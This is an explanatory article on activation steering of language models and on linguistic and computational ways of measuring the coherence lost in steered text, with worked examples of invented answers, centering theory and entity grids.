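# Measuring the Loss of Coherence in Text from Steered Language Models

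## Activation steering and its effect on text

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the model's internal activations while it generates text. Researchers use it to bring out or suppress a concept, a style or a trait, such as anger, flattery or a fondness for weddings, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. However, strong steering damages the writing, which may repeat itself, drift off topic or become unintelligible. Most studies record all these problems as a single score for coherence, which is roughly how well the parts of a text fit together into an understandable whole.

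### How steering works

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each read the vector and add something to it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream* and its value at a given layer and token an *activation*. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early steering work, the vector has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

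Steering adds one more vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation without steering, v is the steering vector that represents the target concept, and the multiplier α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. The remaining layers process the steered activation h′ exactly as they would have processed h.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) explains activation steering with a toy model whose residual stream holds a single number per token. In the prompt "I love dogs", the token "I" has the value 20 when it reaches layer 6. The prompt "wedding" produces the value 36 at the same layer. Steering adds the two values, and the rest of the network processes the sum, 56. With real vectors added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions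 contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

Studies differ in which tokens they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector to the first few positions of the prompt and left the rest alone. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, added theirs at every token after the prompt, and most later work does the same. (Other papers often cite this one as Rimsky et al., after the first author's earlier surname.)

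The value of α means little on its own, because the size of the added vector also depends on the length of v. Turner and colleagues found that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was roughly as long as the activation it was added to, and they used it at α = 10. They estimated that around 90% of what the later layers received then came from the steering vector and the rest from the prompt. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, avoids the ambiguity by scaling v to length 1 and multiplying it by the length of the current activation, so that α = 1 always adds a vector as long as h. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation.

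Adding a steering vector v to an activation h changes both the direction and the length of h. Suppose v is at right angles to h. If the two are equally long, the sum points 45 degrees away from h and is about 1.4 times as long. If v is ten times as long as h, the sum points 84 degrees away, almost entirely along v. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested seven models and found that concept information lies mainly in the direction, but that length matters too. Under strong steering, holding the length fixed may leave less capacity for everything else the context requires. This suggests how text steered toward weddings could become dominated by them and no longer answer the question.

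Researchers can also remove part of a model's activations instead of adding to them as in steering, which is called *ablation*. They set the output of a component, such as an attention head (which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one), to zero and see what the model can no longer do. Researchers mostly use ablation to learn what a component does, though Turner and colleagues consider it related to steering.

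### Where the steering vector comes from

The most common recipe is a difference of means. Researchers collect texts with the trait and texts without it, run both through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract the averages:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Turner and colleagues used the difference between the activations for just two prompts. Adding the activation for "Love" alone did not make GPT-2-XL's text more loving, but adding "Love" minus "Hate" did. This is probably because the activation for "Love" also contains much that is unrelated to love, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice questions. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the answer letter at the end, so the average should contain little besides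 the behaviour.

Steering vectors can also be made from less closely matched text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. An artist rated all 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort wind scale, and the team made a vector by subtracting the mean activation of 117 stormy passages from that of 74 calm ones. Conrad's stormy passages may differ from his calm ones in more than weather. If they also have choppier sentences, for example, the vector will reflect that difference too.

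The other common source is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder gives each feature i a value fᵢ(h), and its decoder stores one direction per feature. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, turned this into a steering vector as follows. They encoded a set of texts with the target behaviour and a matched neutral set, and computed for each feature

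Δᵢ = (mean of fᵢ on the target texts) − (mean of fᵢ on the neutral texts)

They kept the features with the largest Δᵢ, added up their decoder directions and scaled the sum to length 1. This method still compares two sets of texts, but it uses the comparison to select from directions that the autoencoder had already learned.

### Early reports of lost fluency

The first steering papers were mainly about whether steering worked, and they describe damage to the text as a practical limit. Turner and colleagues noted in an appendix that the steering coefficient "cannot be increased indefinitely". For example, a wedding vector at α = 100 made GPT-2-XL write "I don't know what i n the being of it". They also found that changing the last position of the prompt reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because the later tokens could not absorb the change.

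The coefficient at which steered text becomes incoherent varies between vectors. The same team got more or less readable English with the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at α = 2,000, and could not explain why this vector left the text readable when the wedding vector at α = 100 did not. A random vector as long as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at α = 10 changed the output but, surprisingly, left it about as coherent as before.

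Researchers have measured the fluency of steered text using perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. When they steered the model OPT to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, perplexity rose from 8.95 to 24.2. For LLaMA-3 it rose from 5.8 to 8.6. They point out that part of the rise was unavoidable, since a glowing review that suddenly turns negative is surprising even when a person writes it well. The increase therefore reflects both damage to the text and success in changing its tone.

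Panickssery and colleagues measured the behaviour of their steered Llama 2 models with a *model judge*, a language model prompted to rate another model's text. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how much of the target behaviour it showed. Larger multipliers made the writing worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the team kept to a smaller range. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means the paper reports the damage without giving any measure of its size or kind.

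Stickland and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering made answers to demanding chat questions worse, in some cases by as much as if the model had been pre-trained with half the compute. Von Rütte and colleagues found that steered models had higher perplexity on well-written conversations. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects in their own right in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which compared 23 methods and baselines. They measured side effects as the change from the same model's results on the same prompts without steering. As steering strength increased, both the intended effect and the side effects generally grew.

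### Why errors can build up

If steering makes a model pick an odd word, that word becomes part of the input for every later token and makes further odd words more likely. When the steering vector is added at every token, it also influences each new choice directly.

In an installation by Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B generated hundreds or thousands of passages from its own earlier text, and a model judge marked each one as clean or degenerate. The unsteered model's next passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. Bad context is therefore enough to produce more bad text, even without steering at that step. Some of the drop is probably close to automatic, because "degenerate" here includes leaving Conrad's story, and a passage that faithfully continues the wrong story has also left it. In runs with a 100-passage context,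 rejecting flagged candidates before they entered the context cut degenerate output by a factor of two to three.

In the same experiment, steering did not account for all of the incoherence. In runs of 529 passages, the judge flagged 65% of the text under ordinary steering and 50% with no steering. A small model that keeps writing from its own output loses coherence even without steering.

Rejecting passages weakened the match between each passage's intended storminess and the score that a simple classifier read from the model's activations. Wei and colleagues measured this with *Spearman's rank correlation* (ρ), which compares the order of items in two lists. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With the filter on, ρ fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Researchers also use ρ to check raters against each other, but it doesn't detect consistent harshness,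 so a judge who marks every text two points too low can still reach a perfect ρ.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the effect of repeated steering directly by applying the steering vector at each token with probability p and otherwise leaving the activation alone. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily as they steered more of the tokens. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. These results are consistent with errors accumulating, though steering fewer tokens would do less harm even if errors never compounded. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) shows a model under constant steering getting stuck on "Since Since Since..." and proposes a steering strength that starts high and decreases as the text goes on.

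Repeated steering does not always ruin the output, though. Vitenko steered a small reasoning model many times as it worked through a problem, but only at paragraph breaks, each time adding a vector of the same magnitude as the activation. On the GSM8K set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points while the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens. But on competition problems, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, so a good score on easy problems does not guarantee coherent text.

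Several groups propose that a single strong push can produce a bad token because it moves the activation out of the region where the model's activations normally lie, which they call the activation manifold. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit version in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that activations from ordinary inputs stay close to the manifold, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies outside. Under these assumptions, a small α changes the concept and leaves the activation usable, while a large α moves it into a region the later layers were not trained to handle. Eshraghi and colleagues also name leaving the manifold as a cause of incoherent and repetitive text.

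To test their account, Xu and colleagues took questions with two prepared answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. They defined *utility* as the total probability that the model gives to the two answers. Utility was highest near α = 0, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and then levelled off. Curves derived from the manifold assumption fitted these results well. The good fit shows that the assumption is compatible with the data, but I don't think it settles the matter, because they did not measure the distance to the manifold in that fit. Utility is also a narrow measure, since a good third answer lowers it just as gibberish does.

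Mild steering may do so little harm because the later layers correct errors, as Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They fed artificial activations into the middle of several models and found that, layer by layer, these came to behave more like natural ones. In their view, a moderate push moves the activation from one natural region to another, for example from complying with a request to refusing it, and the text stays coherent because the activation still ends up in a natural region. This is compatible with the manifold explanation if the correction has limits. Where those limits lie is an open question, but the behaviour of GPT-2-XL at 100 and 2,000 suggests that they depend heavily on the vector.

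Standard tests do little to detect losses of coherence. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at the steering strengths they used. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B dropped as steering amplified a trait, and that neither knowledge scores nor fluency scores predicted the drop. A model can apparently retain its knowledge and write grammatically but still produce incoherent text. A drop in a judge's coherence score does not show what got worse, where in the text, or by how much.

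## What coherence is and how it differs from fluency

A text is coherent if its parts fit together into one understandable whole, and fluent if its wording is grammatical and natural. Either property can degrade while the other stays intact. Linguists worked out most of the relevant distinctions in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Four example answers

In this invented example, a user asks a model how to organise a closet while a steering vector pushes the model toward cooking. The model might give any of these four answers.

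> Answer A: Take everything out of the closet first, the way a cook clears the counter before dinner. Sort the clothes into those you wear every week and those you wear a few times a year. Hang the everyday clothes at eye level, because they are your salt and olive oil. The rest can go on the top shelf, like the big pot you only need at Christmas.

> Answer B: Take everything out of the closet first. Then sort your clothes the way you would sort ingredients. Keep the ones you use most within reach.

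> Answer C: Velvet hangers stop silk from slipping. Onions turn sweet if they cook slowly. Heavy coats belong at the back. A dull knife is more dangerous than a sharp one. Cedar keeps moths away.

> Answer D: Start by sorting your clothes into piles on the bed. The biggest pile will probably be sweaters, which you only need in cold weather. Cold weather is also when people want soup. A good soup starts with onions, softened slowly in butter. Once they are soft, add stock and two chopped carrots and simmer for half an hour.

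Every sentence in the four answers is grammatical, so checking the fluency of each sentence would reveal no problems. Answer A is coherent, and the steering worked, since the advice is full of kitchen comparisons. The other three lose coherence in different ways.

### Reinhart's three conditions

The linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed in 1980 that a coherent text must be cohesive, consistent and relevant. *COHESENTIA* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) bases its rating scheme for stories written by GPT-3 on these three conditions. It describes cohesion as a condition on the text's form, consistency as a logical condition, and relevance as a pragmatic one, meaning that it depends on the situation in which someone uses the text.

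*Cohesion* requires a formal link between each sentence and what came before, either a reference to something already mentioned or a connective such as "so" or "at the same time". Giora (1985) explains in *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence* that Reinhart required the shared item to be what the later sentence is about, or part of the phrase that sets its scene. The third sentence of answer D qualifies because it is about cold weather, which the second sentence mentions. Maimon and Tsarfaty illustrate a broken reference with "John hid Bill's car keys. It was drunk."

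Michael Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan had given a broader account in *Cohesion in English* (1976). They held that cohesion arises when one element of a text presupposes another, so that a reader needs the second to interpret the first. According to Jenei (2024), in *Referential Cohesion in Academic Writing*, this definition covers all five of the devices they distinguished:

- Reference: "Fold the sweaters. Put *them* on the shelf."
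- Substitution, where a general word stands in for a specific one: "Throw out the wire hangers and buy wooden *ones*."
- Ellipsis, where the writer leaves out words that the reader can recover: "The left side is for shirts, the right for coats."
- Conjunction: "The rod is weak. *So* hang the coats near the ends."
- Lexical cohesion, where the writer repeats a word or uses a related one, such as "sweater" and then "wool".

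*Consistency* requires that all the sentences could be true together. Maimon and Tsarfaty's example of a violation is "She just went home. She is here playing games." None of the four closet answers violates this condition, but an answer that told the user to give away every coat and then hang the coats at the back would.

*Relevance* requires each sentence to bear on the topic of the text and on the context in which it was written. Giora tried to make this more exact by proposing that all the sentences must be about one *discourse topic*, which has to be a full proposition rather than a person or thing. In her example, one speaker remarks that Mary is a smart student. The other agrees, and adds that Mary has nice handwriting, lives with her uncle and sometimes dyes her hair. Every clause is about Mary, but the reply is incoherent because no single claim about Mary covers all of it. A steering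 vector usually stands for something like "cooking" or "weddings", so steered text may mention soup in every sentence and still have no discourse topic.

In 1981, Robert de Beaugrande and Wolfgang Dressler distinguished cohesion from coherence in another way. For them, cohesion concerns the surface of the text, and coherence concerns the concepts and relations underneath it. A text makes sense when there is continuity among these concepts. Answer A is about clothes, how often their owner wears them and where they should go, and each new idea clearly relates to the earlier ones. In answer D, each idea also follows on from the one before, but by the end carrots and stock have no relation to the piles on the bed.

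### Applying the conditions to the four answers

| Answer | Cohesion | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, intact | met | met | met |
| B, loops on one phrase | met | met | unclear |
| C, no links between neighbours | broken | met | broken by two of the five sentences |
| D, ends on a soup recipe | met | met | broken, but the starting point is unclear |

Answer D shows why cohesion is not enough for coherence. Enkvist (1988), in *Interpretability, Text Strategies, and Text Types*, made up a more extreme example that begins "I walked to work. Work is the workaholic's opium. DeQuincey was a romantic." It then moves through moonlit settings, moon dust and laboratories to the fact that "build" is an irregular verb. Enkvist called such text *pseudo-coherent* because it has many links between sentences but makes no sense.

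Giora concluded from a similar chain of sentences about schoolchildren that coherence is not transitive. Each short stretch of the chain reads well, but the whole does not. If sentence *a* coheres with *b*, and *b* with *c*, *a* may still not cohere with *c*. Researchers therefore distinguish local coherence, which is how well each sentence connects to its neighbours, from global coherence, which is how well all the parts serve one topic, purpose or plan. Answer D has only local coherence.

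It is harder to decide where answer D goes wrong. The remark about soup in the third sentence could have been a brief aside, and only the fourth sentence makes it clear that the answer will not return to the closet. A reader checking one sentence at a time might mark either sentence as the first fault.

Giora's own definition also seems too generous, because she counted an irrelevant passage as coherent if the writer marks it as a digression. "Mira lives near Rona. Rona has a moustache" is odd, but adding "by the way" to the second sentence improves it. She set no limit on how far the digression may stray, so answer D would become coherent if its third sentence began "By the way, cold weather is also when people want soup". The marker would explain the change of topic, but the user would still have only half a plan for the closet and a recipe they didn't ask for.

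Answer C raises the opposite question: whether a coherent text needs cohesion at all. Giora argued that it doesn't. One of her examples comes from a poem by Haim Nachman Bialik about a pogrom: "The sun shone. The acacia bloomed. And the butcher slaughtered." The sentences have different subjects, and the word "and" does little to explain how they connect, but together they plainly form a comment on the world's indifference to suffering. Enkvist's example is a short report of a football match in which a goalkeeper lies on the ground, a ball crosses a line and a referee blows for offside. No pronoun or repeated word connects the sentences, but anyone who knows football can follow them.

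Without the sentences about onions and knives, Answer C would be three tips about hangers, coats and cedar. No pronoun or connective would link them, but most people would still accept them as a terse answer to the question. This supports Giora, because it shows that the answer's main fault is the irrelevant material and not the missing links. A defender of cohesion could reply that "hangers", "coats" and "moths" are related words, which Halliday and Hasan would count as lexical cohesion. But if related vocabulary is enough, cohesion becomes hard to distinguish from staying on topic.

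Giora thought that cohesion is mostly a by-product of coherence. People who stick to a subject keep mentioning the same things, which helps readers see what the subject is. If she is right, a drop in cohesive links in a steered text is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the text is incoherent.

Answer B is the hardest case for Reinhart's conditions. Its repeated sentence is cohesive, cannot contradict itself and gives sensible advice about closets, yet nobody would call it a good answer. The best argument against it comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which Maimon and Tsarfaty connect with the relevance condition. Grice held that people expect each other to be relevant and to avoid needless length, and the second and third copies add nothing but length. But B meets the relevance condition if relevance means only that each sentence is about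 the topic.

A rating scheme for steered text should probably treat repetition as a separate fault. Maimon and Tsarfaty warn that Reinhart's conditions, which she devised for human language, may not cover every error a model makes.

### Whether coherence is in the text or in the reader

Reinhart's conditions suggest that an analyst can find coherence by inspecting the text. Other linguists think coherence depends on how readers interpret the text. Morgan (1978) argued for this view in *Toward a Rational Model of Discourse Comprehension* by disputing Halliday and Hasan's analysis of an example: "Wash and core six cooking apples. Put them into a fireproof dish." They had said that the link between "them" and the apples makes the two sentences a text. Morgan asked how a reader knows that "them" means the apples and not, say, two of the writer's uncles. The reader can work this out only by assuming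 that the recipe is coherent, so the link cannot be what makes it coherent.

Morgan proposed instead that readers look for the writer's plan. They ask why the writer included each sentence and why it comes at that point. They use the answers to form a hypothesis about the writer's overall goal, which they revise as they read and use to predict what comes next. They judge a text incoherent when they cannot find a plan that its parts serve, or decide that there isn't one.

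On this account, relevance is a relation between something a writer does and a goal. Describing a new driveway is irrelevant in the middle of a recipe for Wienerschnitzel, but it might suit a different goal. This view explains the problem with answer B better than Reinhart's conditions do, because the second copy of the sentence doesn't advance any plan for the closet.

The reader-based view also explains why the same text can be coherent to one person and not to another. Enkvist's football report would puzzle someone who had never seen a match. He therefore described coherence as "a matter of successful processing" and denied that any list of linguistic structures could define it.

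If a text is coherent whenever a determined reader can find some purpose in it, hardly any output from a steered model would count as incoherent. The entry *Coherence* in the *Living Handbook of Narratology* cites Gillian Brown and George Yule, who argued in 1983 that people assume a message is coherent until the evidence against this is overwhelming. A 1913 poem by the Russian futurist Alexei Kruchenykh consists largely of invented syllables and describes nothing, but Enkvist could still read it as a revolt against literary convention.

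The two views lead to different ways of measuring coherence. If coherence is in the text, a program can look for it by counting pronouns, connectives or repeated nouns. The same text then always gets the same result, and researchers can process thousands of answers with little effort. But a text can contain these links without being coherent, as answer D does. Morgan anticipated this problem when he wrote that even if coherent texts turned out to have more pronouns, it would be a mistake to conclude that pronouns make a text coherent. People use many pronouns when they say a lot about one or two things.

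If coherence depends on the reader, researchers need to ask readers and report who they were and what they knew, including whether they saw the prompt and knew that a steered model wrote the text. Someone who believes that a person wrote answer D may try harder to explain the soup than someone who has just read fifty answers that all ended in the kitchen. Disagreement between raters could then reflect real differences in how they understood the text, not just carelessness. Maimon and Tsarfaty suggest that people differ over relevance because some of them supply connections that make a stray detail fit. A model judge is also a reader in this sense, and may interpret text too generously.

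The handbook entry mostly treats the dispute as a division of labour, which is reasonable for measurement. Features of the text can show where something has changed, readers can show whether the change makes the text harder to understand, and neither is a good substitute for the other.

Coherence also comes in degrees. The entry distinguishes a minimal standard, under which a text need only make sense as a whole, from a maximal one, under which every part must be indispensable. The maximal standard is too strict for most purposes, since a novel can lose a few sentences without anyone noticing. Answer A would also fail it, because the advice would still make sense without the mention of olive oil.

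### Fluency

Text can be fluent without being coherent, or coherent without being fluent, so a low score for one is poor evidence about the other. Answers C and D are fluent but incoherent. Everyday speech is often coherent but not fluent, as Enkvist pointed out. People start sentences they don't finish, correct themselves and muddle their grammar, and others understand them without difficulty.

Maimon and Tsarfaty tried to separate coherence from fluency by correcting the grammar and punctuation of their stories by hand before anyone rated them. This works well for small slips, but some errors affect both coherence and fluency. In the example about the car keys, changing "It was drunk" to "He was drunk" looks like a routine correction, but it also removes the fault the example was meant to illustrate.

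Coherence is even harder to separate from fluency in badly damaged text. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector made GPT-2-XL write "I don't know what i n the being of it", and an editor could not correct the grammar of that sentence without first guessing what it meant. Text this damaged has no intelligible parts to fit together, so there is little point in assessing its coherence separately from its fluency.

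### Truth

A coherent text can be entirely false. Consistency only requires that the sentences could all be true together, which is why fiction can be coherent. Answer A would have been just as coherent with an added claim that wool sweaters shrink on a hanger, which is wrong because they tend to stretch.

Coherence still depends partly on knowledge about the world. Reinhart's condition, in the wording that Giora quotes, applies "given our common assumptions about the world". In one of Maimon and Tsarfaty's examples, a speaker says that their father is dead and that he has therefore decided to smoke a pipe. This is grammatical, and it is absurd only because dead people don't make decisions. It might be fine in a ghost story. According to Morgan, readers assume an imagined world works like the real one until they have reason to think otherwise.

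This leaves no sharp line between a false statement and an inconsistent one. Maimon and Tsarfaty's list of faults includes information "inconsistent with your knowledge about the world", and a rater could easily apply it to an ordinary factual mistake. Suppose a cooking vector makes the model advise the user to simmer the sweaters for an hour before folding them. Simmering sweaters is possible, and people who dye wool do something similar. But it has nothing to do with organising a closet, so the advice is better described as irrelevant than as false or inconsistent.

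### Instruction following

If the model had ignored the closet and written a good soup recipe from the first word, the answer would be coherent on its own but useless to the person who asked. The recipe keeps to one topic, so it would break the relevance condition only if the rater counted the question as part of the text, which would make the recipe an abrupt, unexplained change of subject. Two raters who agreed about everything in the recipe could therefore give it opposite scores because only one of them saw the prompt.

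Maimon and Tsarfaty's list partly deals with this by separating irrelevance to the title from irrelevance to the earlier sentences of the story. The same approach would work for steered answers, with one question about relevance to the prompt and another about relevance to the rest of the answer. The pure soup recipe would fail only the first question, while answer D would fail both.

A reply can also be coherent without doing what the other person wanted. In an example from Brown and Yule that the handbook entry retells, one member of a couple says "There's the doorbell" and the other replies "I'm in the bath". The reply has no formal link to the remark and doesn't get the door opened, but it is coherent because it explains why the speaker can't answer the door. A model that declined to discuss closets and explained why would be coherent in the same way.

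### Literary strangeness

Some writers break these conditions on purpose. In *What's a Coherent Text?*, Giora (1985) discusses a passage from Gertrude Stein's novel *Ida* about a husband who comes from Montana but was not born there and has not lived there. Nearly every sentence is about the husband, but Giora could find no proposition that covered them all and concluded that the passage had no coherent reading. A reader who thinks Stein is playing with what it means to come from somewhere might disagree. According to the handbook entry, stories that defy normal expectations about time, goals or causes are not always incoherent, and expectations vary between cultures, periods and genres.

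The hardest comparison for answer B is a poem that Claus Bremer published in 1968. It repeats the line "immer schon in der reihe bleiben" (roughly, "always stay in line") 52 times. Enkvist points out that no reader will obediently go through every line, and that the joke is how this impatience makes the command absurd. The poem would score far worse than answer B on any count of repeated phrases, but it is coherent because readers can see why someone would write it that way. The same would be true of a model's output that repeated one line because the user had asked for a poem about obedience, so a rater needs to see the prompt before treating repetition as damage.

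## Local coherence: links between neighbouring sentences

A sentence can connect to the one before it by mentioning the same things, by giving a reason for it or a contrast to it, or by using related words. Researchers have built measures of local coherence on each of these links, for tasks such as grading essays and ordering the sentences of a summary. The measures can pick out answer C, whose sentences have little to do with their neighbours. They do badly on the loop in answer B, because a copy of the previous sentence has all the links they measure.

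### Centering theory

Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein set out *centering theory* in a 1995 paper, proposing that each sentence focuses on one thing and that a text is more coherent when neighbouring sentences keep the same focus. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reprint two short stories from that paper. In both, John goes to a music store to buy a piano. Every sentence of the first story is about John. The second gives the same facts but switches between John and the store, and it is harder to say what it is about.

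The theory tracks the focus with two kinds of *centre*. The *forward-looking centres* of a sentence are all the things it mentions, ranked by grammatical role, with the subject first, then the object, then everything else. The top one is the *preferred centre*, a guess at what the next sentence will be about. The *backward-looking centre* links a sentence to the one before it. It is the highest-ranked centre of the previous sentence that the new sentence mentions again. The first sentence of a text therefore has none.

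Each step from one sentence to the next is then one of four transitions:

| | Same backward-looking centre as before (or there was none before) | New backward-looking centre |
|---|---|---|
| It is also the preferred centre | Continue | Smooth-shift |
| It is not the preferred centre | Retain | Rough-shift |

Continue is the best transition, followed by Retain, Smooth-shift and Rough-shift. By a separate rule, a sentence that uses a pronoun for anything in the previous sentence must also use one for the backward-looking centre.

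Suppose the story has reached "He arrived just as the store was closing for the day." If the next sentence is "He ran to the door", John is both the backward-looking centre and the subject, so the transition is a Continue. If the next sentence is instead "It was closing just as John arrived", John is still the backward-looking centre, but the store is now the subject, so the transition is a Retain. This sentence also breaks the pronoun rule, because it uses a pronoun for the store but not for John.

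Centering theory works fairly well on answer D. After an initial Continue, the answer makes three Smooth-shifts in a row, from piles to cold weather, from cold weather to soup and from soup to onions. Checking only for a link between neighbouring sentences would miss this warning sign. The shifts don't prove a fault, though, because a good explanation of how fleece becomes yarn and then a sweater might shift in the same way. In answer C, no sentence mentions anything from the one before, so there are no backward-looking centres. In answer B, each copy of the looping sentence is about the same clothes as the one before, so each counts as a Continue.

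### The entity grid

Grosz and her colleagues decided in advance which transitions are good, but Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata (2008) let a program learn this from examples. Their *entity grid* is a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity (a person or thing the text mentions). Each cell holds S if the entity is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has some other role, and – if it is absent. When a sentence mentions an entity twice, the cell holds the higher-ranked role.

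Their example is a six-sentence summary of news about the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. Microsoft's column reads S, O, S, S, –, S from top to bottom. The column for "earnings", which only the last sentence mentions, has five dashes followed by an O. The program counts the transitions between vertically adjacent cells. With 15 entities and five steps between sentences, there are 75 transitions. Six of them go from S to –, so the probability of that transition is 6/75 = 0.08. The four symbols allow 16 transitions, whose probabilities together describe the text. A classifier then learns which probabilities are typical of coherent text.

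The grids below apply this to three of the closet answers. They leave out the reader ("you"), "everything", expressions of time and set phrases such as "at eye level". "Those", "the ones" and "the rest" count as clothes.

Answer A:

| Sentence | closet | cook | counter | clothes | salt | oil | shelf | pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | S | O | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | – | O | – | – | – | – |
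| 3 | – | – | – | S | X | X | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | S | – | – | X | X |

Answer B, with its looping sentence about keeping things within reach written three times (sentences 3 to 5):

| Sentence | closet | clothes | ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | – | – |
| 2 | – | O | O |
| 3 | – | O | – |
| 4 | – | O | – |
| 5 | – | O | – |

Answer C:

| Sentence | hangers | silk | onions | coats | knife | cedar | moths |
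|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | S | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | S | – | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | S | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | – | S | O |

A simple measure of continuity is the share of transitions in which the entity appears in both sentences.

| Answer | Transitions | Entity in both sentences | From S to – | From – to – |
|---|---|---|---|---|
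| A | 24 | 2/24 = 0.08 | 1/24 = 0.04 | 12/24 = 0.50 |
| B | 12 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 0 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| C | 28 | 0 | 4/28 = 0.14 | 18/28 = 0.64 |

Answer B scores three times as high as answer A for continuity, partly because of the loop. If the looping sentence appears n times, the grid has 3(n + 1) transitions, and n of them go from O to O. The share of O-to-O transitions is therefore n/(3(n + 1)), so the text's score rises as the model repeats the sentence, with a share of 0.17 for one copy, 0.25 for three and 0.30 for ten.

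Answer A scores low because the steering added kitchen comparisons, as intended, and this effect matters in any study of steering. Five of the answer's eight columns (cook, counter, salt, oil and pot) come from those comparisons, and each of these things appears only once. Without them, the share would be 2/9, or 0.22, so they cut the continuity score by more than half.

Barzilay and Lapata's model learns how much weight to give each transition rather than always rewarding continuity, so it might learn to penalise loops if its training examples contained some. The grid also depends on other software to identify grammatical roles and phrases that refer to the same thing. The system they used to match these phrases scored 70.4 and 63.4 out of 100 on two standard tests. Newer tools are better, but badly damaged text could easily confuse them too.

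### Discourse relations

Two neighbouring sentences can share an entity and still not make sense together. Jurafsky and Martin compare two ways to continue "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul": "She had to attend a conference" and "She likes spinach". Both keep Jane as the subject, so both are a Continue in centering theory, and both take Jane from S to S in an entity grid. Only the first makes sense, because the conference is a reason for the journey. Linguists call such links *discourse relations*, which also include contrast, elaboration and order in time.

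Annotators have labelled discourse relations by hand in two well-known collections. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, they marked connectives such as "because" and "as a result", the two pieces of text that each one joins, and the relation it expresses. Some connectives are ambiguous, such as "since", which can express a cause or a time. Where two neighbouring sentences had no connective, the annotators chose one that fit and labelled the relation it expressed. The collection has about 18,000 relations with a connective and 16,000 without, in four broad classes: temporal, contingency (which includes cause), comparison (which includes contrast) and expansion.

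The other collection, the RST Discourse Treebank, follows *rhetorical structure theory*. Its annotators joined clauses into larger and larger units until a single tree covered the whole text, whereas the Penn labels apply only to pairs. In most relations, one part is more central to the writer's purpose and the other supports it. The collection contains 385 documents and uses 78 relations.

A discourse parser is a program that tries to label relations as the annotators do, and connectives make this much easier. In 2009, Pitler and Nenkova sorted connectives into the four Penn classes with 94% accuracy. Without a connective, the task is still hard. The best model tested in *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (Wang and Wu, 2026) chose the right class 73.1% of the time. Wang and Wu had a large language model explain each correct label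 in their training data, then trained a much smaller model to produce both the label and the explanation. Without the explanations, the small model scored 71.8%. They also list ChatGPT at 50.2%, but this result comes from a 2024 study, and current models may well do better. *DiscoTrack* (2025) tests language models on a finer version of the task, with 17 relations, in several languages.

An error rate of one in four is a serious problem when most neighbouring sentences have no connective, as in answer C. A parser that must choose one of four classes will also assign a relation between velvet hangers and sweet onions, so anyone scoring steered text needs a parser that can output "no relation". Answer B is a problem even for a perfect parser, because the Penn scheme has an "equivalence" label for a sentence that restates another, and that label would be reasonable for every copy in the loop.

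### Similarity between adjacent sentences

The simplest measure needs no grammar. A program turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine of the angle between neighbouring vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In 1998, Peter Foltz and colleagues defined the coherence of a text with n sentences as the average over all neighbouring pairs:

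coherence = [cos(s₁, s₂) + cos(s₂, s₃) + … + cos(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)] / (n − 1)

This average stays the same if the sentences are put in reverse order, because the cosine of two vectors doesn't depend on which comes first. Foltz and colleagues added up the vectors of a sentence's words to get the sentence's vector, so scrambling the words within a sentence made no difference either, but modern embeddings do take word order into account.

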